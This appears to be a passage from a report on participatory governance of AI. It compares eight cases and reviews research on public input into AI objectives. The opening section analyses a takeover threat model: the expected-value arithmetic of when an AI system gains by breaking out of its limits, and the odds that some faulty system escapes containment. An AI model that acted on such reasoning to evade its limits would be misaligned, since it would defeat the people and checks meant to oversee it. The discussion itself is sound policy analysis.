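The critics also object that limited systems would lose to unlimited ones. A system that keeps acquiring money and computing power can use them to acquire more, while one that stops at "enough" falls behind. A world of limited systems may therefore not be a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing strategy alone. One developer or one faulty system may exceed the limits even if most communities respect them.

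A simple calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose a system that abandons its limits succeeds with probability *p* and gains *g*. If it fails, others shut it out and it loses *c*. On average, abandoning the limits pays only if

*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

If success gains 9 and failure loses 1, breaking out is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 10 percent. If success means lasting control over everyone else and gains 999, a chance above 0.1 percent is enough. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why defences that usually work don't reassure critics who expect the gain to be enormous.

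Tang accepts that unlimited systems would win where attack is easier than defence, and proposes changing those conditions, for example with better security, ways to check whether an AI agent represents a real person, and cooperation among many defenders. These measures would reduce *p* and increase *c* until staying within the limits became the better strategy. One supporter adds that continually updating a single enormous model may use so much energy that groups of specialised systems can compete with it. These groups could also refuse to share their collective knowledge with any system that broke the rules.

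Deterrence works only on a system that responds to it. A faulty one might try to break out even when the odds are poor. If 1,000 systems each tried once, with an independent 0.1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 63 percent. The outcome would then depend on whether the others could still contain it.

The two sides also disagree about what advanced AI will be like. Tang thinks the fear of a relentless maximiser reflects ideas about AI that predate language models trained on vast amounts of human conversation. Critics think that any sufficiently capable system will tend to plan towards goals, whatever its designers intended, because planning is useful for difficult tasks. They expect that training which only weakly discourages such planning will fail as systems improve.

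The critics would need to show that systems trained and engineered to stay within limits escape them more often as they become more capable, and that the first to escape would gain too great an advantage for the others to contain it. Tang would need to show that the limits hold when a capable system actively tries to get around them, and that many limited systems together can detect and stop an unlimited one in time. Tang would also have to explain why companies that profit from growth would build systems designed to stop growing. Taiwan made Meta accept a costly rule by threatening fines larger than Meta's local profits, but the company could still send the blocked ads to other countries, and an AI developer might likewise move its unlimited systems somewhere with weaker laws.

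## What the eight cases have in common and where they differ

In six of the eight cases, people outside the organisation could only inform or advise those who set the objective. The exceptions are the Pittsburgh food charity, where participants' models voted in a prototype, and Community Notes, where volunteers' ratings determine which notes appear.

| Case | Who chose the objective | Who gave input | When | Their power | How input changed the system | How anyone checked the results |
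|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's 2018 ranking | Executives and staff | A panel of users | Before and after launch | To answer surveys | Staff turned an idea from a survey into points for comments, shares and likes | Internal tests and user surveys |
| Boston's school timetable | School officials | Parents and school staff | Before the program ran | To advise; families later stopped the plan by protesting | Officials drew four aims from surveys and meetings | Forecasts on the district's own measures |
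| Pittsburgh's food rescue | Donors, recipients, volunteers and staff, with researchers | 23 people from those groups | Throughout the design | Votes in the prototype, but not on its adoption | A Borda count combined models of their judgements | A simulation on past donations, and interviews |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | City officials | A council of benefit recipients and advocates | About two years into the work | To advise | Developers removed age and other factors | Bias tests and a live pilot |
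| The GPT-4o update | OpenAI | ChatGPT users | After single answers | None over how OpenAI used the ratings | Ratings became a reward signal | Test questions, expert testers and an A/B test |
| Rules for Claude and ChatGPT | Anthropic and OpenAI, partly from public input | About 1,000 people in each exercise | Before training (Anthropic); after the rules existed (OpenAI) | To advise | Anthropic trained a research model on popular statements; OpenAI's staff picked amendments | Comparisons between models; agreement with people's rankings |
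| Community Notes | X's staff | Volunteer contributors | Continuously | To decide on notes, but not on the formula | The formula combines their ratings | Outside studies of X's public data |
| Taiwan's assembly | The government | 447 people, most of them chosen by lot | While the government was preparing a law | To advise | Officials compared their views with the bill | The ministry's counts of scam ads, and Meta's tests |

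Timing affected what people could contribute. Boston asked families early, when almost everything was still open, but they had no timetable to react to. Amsterdam's council had a real design to criticise, but by then the city had spent two years on it. A participatory loop is meant to avoid this dilemma by asking people at both points, but in practice organisers run into at least eight difficulties.

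### Deciding who is affected

Each organiser had to decide which affected people to include, and each left some out. The clients of Pittsburgh's food pantries had no models of their own. Anthropic asked only Americans. Taiwan's lottery could not include people in the countries where Meta's system showed the blocked ads instead.

*RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) examined how 37 participatory AI projects found their participants. Most projects recruited either the system's users or the workers who label its data. Some teams acknowledged leaving out people who were harder to involve, such as patients whose health workers would use a new tool.

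A common remedy is to ask somebody else to speak for the missing group, as employees of recipient organisations did in Pittsburgh. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, which reviewed 80 published projects and interviewed 12 researchers, describes teachers standing in for children and actors for patients. Stand-ins may know a group well but still want something different. For example, a pantry director might ask for larger deliveries when clients would prefer evening opening hours.

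In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) count everyone a system affects as a stakeholder, which often means the general public. They accept that few people are experts in machine learning, and suggest that campaign groups or regulators could represent those affected. That makes participation manageable but brings back the problem of relying on stand-ins.

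### Recruiting, paying and keeping people

Fewer than 1 percent of Taiwan's text messages produced a valid response. Kim and colleagues cite interviews by Kallina and Singh in which 70 percent of the AI practitioners said their samples were not inclusive enough. Some groups were hard to identify or contact and had little reason to take part. Online sessions and flexible hours have helped some projects.

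Keeping participants is also difficult. Only 15 of Pittsburgh's 23 participants reached the session where they could check their models. If every round lost people at that rate, about six would remain after three rounds. Organisers can instead recruit new people each time. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (2026) describes a workshop series that did this. The organisers heard from more people, but those who made things in the first workshop missed the discussion of their work in the third.

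Pay varies widely. Participants in Pittsburgh earned $10 an hour, while Kim and colleagues gave AI researchers $50 gift cards for hour-long interviews. The comparison is rough because the two projects took place years apart and involved different tasks. Still, a parent who has to hire a babysitter would lose money at $10 an hour.

### Giving people enough information

Anthropic had less to explain about AI because it admitted only people who already followed the subject. OpenAI had its participants judge sample answers without asking them to read its rules. Taiwan provided videos and experts, and support for making platforms disclose their algorithms fell sharply.

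*Editorial Alignment* (Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues, 2026) argues that organisers need participants to evaluate a system, but people who don't understand it tend to just react to it. Organisers may then be tempted to collect these reactions as data and skip the discussion. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) adds that residents need to learn about the technology and engineers need to learn about residents' lives, and that the effort this takes affects who is willing to join.

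Information doesn't always produce agreement. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) reports a study in which 28 Montréal residents rated and ranked pictures of streets, partly in small groups. Discussion brought them closer on some criteria, but disagreements remained. Across two such studies, people agreed more about some visible features than about whether a street was inclusive.

As participants learn about an issue, their views may also diverge from those of the public they represent. After Taiwan's assembly, most people who had not attended probably still wanted platforms to disclose their algorithms. A government that follows the assembly where it disagrees with the public has to explain its reasons to the people who did not attend. Organisers also influence the result by choosing the videos and the experts.

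### Turning words into an objective

People usually express their concerns in words, and somebody has to turn those words into numbers or instructions that engineers can use. Boston's officials reduced a year of surveys and meetings to four aims. Mushkani worked for two years with 30 community organisations in Montréal, which supplied 634 concepts related to inclusive public space. The project condensed these into six criteria, collected 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images on those criteria, and used the comparisons to train an image generator.

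Enni and colleagues, who worked with the editors of a Nordic online encyclopedia, faced a different problem. An experienced editor may see at once that a text is unacceptable without being able to say which rule it breaks. When professionals describe their standards in the abstract, they tend to repeat official policy or rationalise their own habits. So the researchers gave the editors passages written by a language model. The editors worked on them alone, then discussed them together and wrote an "editorial standard" for the model's output.

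The editors can read and revise this document more easily than a set of weights. But engineers still have to find a way to make the model follow it, then test whether it does. The editors also share an employer and a profession, so writing one standard was probably much easier for them than it would be for a city's residents.

### Keeping pace with a changing system

*Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment* (Zent, Khadar and colleagues, 2026) warns that developers now release large models so quickly that people's input can be out of date before anyone uses it. Similarly, Community Notes changed while volunteers were working on it, as AI systems began to write many of the notes the volunteers rated.

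People's views change too, sometimes because they are taking part. A researcher interviewed for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* found that many participants had different priorities by the end of the process, and compared modelling their values to "trying to hit a moving target". Zent and colleagues point out that people may change an answer because they have learned something, because they are tired, or because the questions came in a different order. Asking people why they changed their answers, as part of a participatory loop, could help distinguish these reasons.

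Mushkani proposes that cities write expiry dates and conditions for renewed approval into their contracts for AI systems. The *kami* in Tang's Civic AI proposal would also shut down unless people renewed them. Such rules put the burden on those who want to keep a system. In most of the eight cases, however, the system continued unless its owner decided to change it.

### Resisting capture and fake participants

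Organised groups can dominate a process that anyone may join. Better-off families were prominent in Boston's protests, and two Telegram channels urged their subscribers to vote down Community Notes. Zent and colleagues expect that people who want to corrupt the data will be drawn to online communities that help train models. The organisers would then have to decide how much each contribution should count.

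Choosing people by lot offers some protection against pressure groups, but less than it might seem. Suppose one person in 1,000 belongs to such a group. A perfectly random assembly of 450 would probably include one member of the group or none. But if half the group's members accept an invitation and only 1 percent of other people do, the assembly would include about 21 people from the group.

AI has also made it cheap to invent participants. In 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them, disclosed that researchers had posted AI-generated comments there without permission. Some researchers openly use language models to simulate the people they would otherwise interview. Simulated people never drop out, but they have no stake in the result and can't report harm from experience.

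*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) also warns that the losing side could discredit a fair process by falsely claiming it was manipulated. Public records help answer such claims. For example, researchers can check allegations about Community Notes because X publishes the ratings.

### Showing people what changed

Participants in Pittsburgh could compare two models of their own judgement, see where each went wrong and choose between them. Few projects go this far. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* found 68 projects that gathered people's preferences or values through methods such as surveys and interviews, and 57 of them contacted people only once. Those 57 did not complete a participatory loop, because nobody went back to ask them whether the result was right.

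Birhane and colleagues argue that some benefits of taking part, such as new skills or a sense of power, appear slowly and are hard to measure, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis may undervalue them. That is a fair point, but organisers should still report what they did with people's input.

### Giving someone authority to stop the system

Boston, Amsterdam and OpenAI all withdrew something, and in each case the organisation itself made the decision. But families' protests pushed Boston into it, complaints alerted OpenAI, and Amsterdam's council had asked the city to stop long before it did.

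None of the 80 projects reviewed in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* let participants reject AI as a solution. This is partly because the review looked for papers about the design of AI systems, and if a community had refused a system at the start, there would probably have been no such paper. But the result also fits the interviews, in which interviewees said they could often discuss how to use AI but not whether to use it.

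Birhane and colleagues describe a community that did refuse. In 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. They declined to share the recordings with companies because they wanted Māori people to build the technology and benefit from it. They could enforce this because they held the data. Amsterdam's benefit recipients could not withhold their records, because the city already had them.

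### Unpaid work and public relations

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane, Moss and colleagues argue that many people already take part in AI without knowing it. People train image recognition when they solve reCAPTCHA puzzles, and help Google Maps predict traffic by carrying a phone. Others are paid for such work but get little credit. Birhane and colleagues note that more than 49,000 online workers in 167 countries helped check the pictures in ImageNet, a dataset behind much of modern image recognition.

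Sloane and colleagues want companies to ask for consent, let people opt out, and pay those who agree. This would improve the position of ChatGPT users whose ratings OpenAI uses in training, but it would not give them any power. Data labellers are paid but usually have no say in the objective, while Community Notes volunteers have a say in each decision and are unpaid.

The second charge is "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses a consultation to make its decisions look legitimate. Sloane and colleagues take their examples partly from urban planning, where some cities require developers to hold workshops before they can get a permit. Experts may then ignore what people say in them. Sloane and colleagues also see a conflict between serious participation and how technology companies make money. A company profits by selling one product in many places at little extra cost, but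 serious participation has to start again in each place.

Their paper is a short position paper that does not measure how often any of this happens. The eight cases support parts of its argument. OpenAI's users supplied useful data but had no control over it, and the developers in Amsterdam adopted some of the council's smaller recommendations, though its main one was turned down. Pittsburgh is partly a counterexample, because the charity's participants were paid and had votes in the prototype.

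### The limits of participation

Birhane and colleagues, several of whom worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, argue that even an honest process has limits, mainly because a company's panel cannot replace democratic government. People on a panel have only the rights the company gives them, whereas citizens have a right to hold their government to account. This difference matters most when a system enforces the law or affects the whole public.

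They also distinguish being included from taking part, since someone can attend every meeting and never speak or vote. The people who are left out altogether are often the worst off, such as those who read poorly, have no spare time or don't know the right people.

More than 400 people from over 20 countries joined Masakhane, an online community that works on African languages. Members voted on meeting agendas, gathered and checked the data themselves, and produced benchmarks for machine translation from English into 39 languages. Birhane and colleagues see a risk in this success, because companies with more computing power could use the work to build profitable products and give little back. They do not report that this has happened.

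### How much power projects share

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* provides the broadest evidence on how much influence participants get:

| What happened | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Participants helped shape the user interface | 80 |
| Project leaders chose most of the participants | 74 |
| The same people took part more than once | 18 |
| Participants helped shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
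| Participants had input into the model, its objective or its decision thresholds | 8 |
| Community members took part from beginning to end | 3 |

By this standard, Pittsburgh was a rare case. In most projects, people gave input on how a system should look or how it should be explained, after someone else had decided what it was for.

The researchers interviewed for the review mostly wanted to do more, and blamed short deadlines, targets set by senior managers, and grants that ran out for holding them back. One said that "participatory" often meant two hours of someone's time, but thought this was better than nothing. The review argues instead that a token exercise can take the place of a more serious one and leave people worse off than no participation would.

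The review covers work published by 2023, mainly at computing conferences, and may have missed projects that used other terms. Zent and colleagues suspect that community-led projects often don't call themselves participatory. If so, the review understates how much power the most successful groups have. It is probably still a reasonable guide to what AI researchers do.

### The Democracy Levels framework

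Ovadya and colleagues accept that existing efforts are imperfect, and offer a way of telling how far each has gone. Their framework has six levels, modelled on the scale that engineers use for self-driving cars. Applied to a chatbot's rules on flattery, the levels would work like this:

| Level | Who decides |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company writes the rules alone |
| 1 | A public process makes recommendations, which the company interprets as it likes |
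| 2 | The public process writes usable rules, which take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them under criteria it fixed in advance |
| 3 | The company has to adopt the rules if they are feasible |
| 4 | A binding process also starts automatically under agreed conditions, such as the release of a new model |
| 5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how such processes take place |

They place Anthropic's public constitution at level 1. It could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had set criteria beforehand for merging, rewording and accepting statements, and level 3 if it had promised to adopt the result. One organisation can be at several levels at once. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions on individual posts, which is level 4, but its advice on general policy is only level 1. In Community Notes, the level similarly differs between decisions on single notes and decisions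 on the formula.

Like Arnstein's ladder, the levels rank power. Ovadya and colleagues assess quality separately, asking, for example, whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the process can withstand manipulation, and whether the company is legally and technically able to bind itself. They warn against giving binding power to a process that does badly on these points. The distinction is useful for cases like Meta's Oversight Board, which has considerable power over posts but was never meant to represent the public.

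The framework partly answers the charge of participation-washing, because a company at level 1 can't credibly claim to have handed over a decision. But it doesn't give the company a reason to move up. Ovadya and colleagues argue that sharing power may harm a company less than losing the public's trust or facing forced changes later, but they don't test this or show that higher levels lead to better decisions. Some of them work for Meta or for the foundation that maintains the framework.

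They also reply to people who reject the whole idea and would leave choices to each user. They agree that individual choice is right for most decisions, but not when other people bear the consequences or when switching to another system is difficult. The case for a collective decision is strongest when a system affects outsiders, they can't easily avoid it, and the effects are large enough to make a collective process worthwhile. Smart Check would easily meet the first two conditions, because welfare applicants can't choose a different city hall.

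Ovadya and colleagues respond to the view that governments should simply regulate AI by arguing that governments are slow, AI crosses borders, and companies know more about their own systems than governments do. This argument is compatible with Birhane and colleagues' warning about replacing democratic institutions if a company's process operates within the law. The two positions would conflict if the company used its process as an argument against having a law.

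Another objection is that voting and debate would slow AI down and help undemocratic countries. Ovadya and colleagues think better methods can make democratic processes faster. Taiwan's assembly gives their view some support because it deliberated for only one afternoon, but preparing the assembly and acting on its results took much longer.

### Two proposals from 2026

Bachmann and colleagues want collective decisions at every stage of development, from whether to build the system at all to the choice of training data, labels, type of model and objective. They match each stage with methods from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, which can show what a particular voting rule guarantees. They note that different groups might deserve different weights at different stages, and suggest letting a deliberative council set those weights with advice from experts, to stop engineers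 from overriding the public on technical grounds.

This would address the finding that participants rarely influence more than the interface. But it would make recruitment much harder, because each stage would need people with enough time and knowledge. Somebody would also have to choose the council. Bachmann and colleagues say they aim to clarify where such decisions arise, and they don't test a working procedure.

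Zent and colleagues would start with groups that already exist, such as Wikipedia's editors and the members of some discussion forums, who have shared goals, written rules and ways of settling disputes. Researchers would read those rules before asking for anyone's time. Members would then debate a model's output where they usually meet, revise their own rules as they learned, and have the power to refuse the project. Wikipedia's editors have already helped build and check models that judge the quality of edits.

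This makes people easier to find and keep, and they would see the results because they use the site. Zent and colleagues admit that active members could drown out quiet ones, and that some forums are so tired of researchers that they have banned surveys. Most of their detailed examples are hypothetical. The proposal also suits local tools better than general chatbots. ChatGPT's users are not a community by the paper's definition, and nobody yet knows how to combine the conclusions of many separate communities in one model.

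### Choices behind metrics, and counting behind participation

Every metric in the eight cases depended on somebody's choice. Facebook's staff decided how many likes a comment was worth. Boston's officials chose not to penalise large changes to start times, and Amsterdam's developers picked one of several ways to count wrongful flags. They could learn the effects of these choices from data, but not whose interests should come first.

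The participatory processes, in turn, depended on counting. Pittsburgh used the Borda count, Anthropic multiplied the approval rates of two groups, and Taiwan's ministry treated a score of 6 out of 10 as support. Even Masakhane, which had no company or government in charge, put its agendas to a vote.

Small decisions about counting can change the conclusion. When Mushkani tested the Montréal image generator with residents, 700 judgements favoured the trained version, 300 favoured the original and 1,100 were neutral. The trained version won 70 percent of the judgements that expressed a preference, but only 33 percent of all judgements. Mushkani argues for discussing the neutral answers further instead of forcing them into a ranking.

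Bao and colleagues report that the makers of training datasets often filter out examples on which raters disagree, which teaches models to imitate a consensus that doesn't exist. Developers who do this settle the raters' disagreement without telling them.
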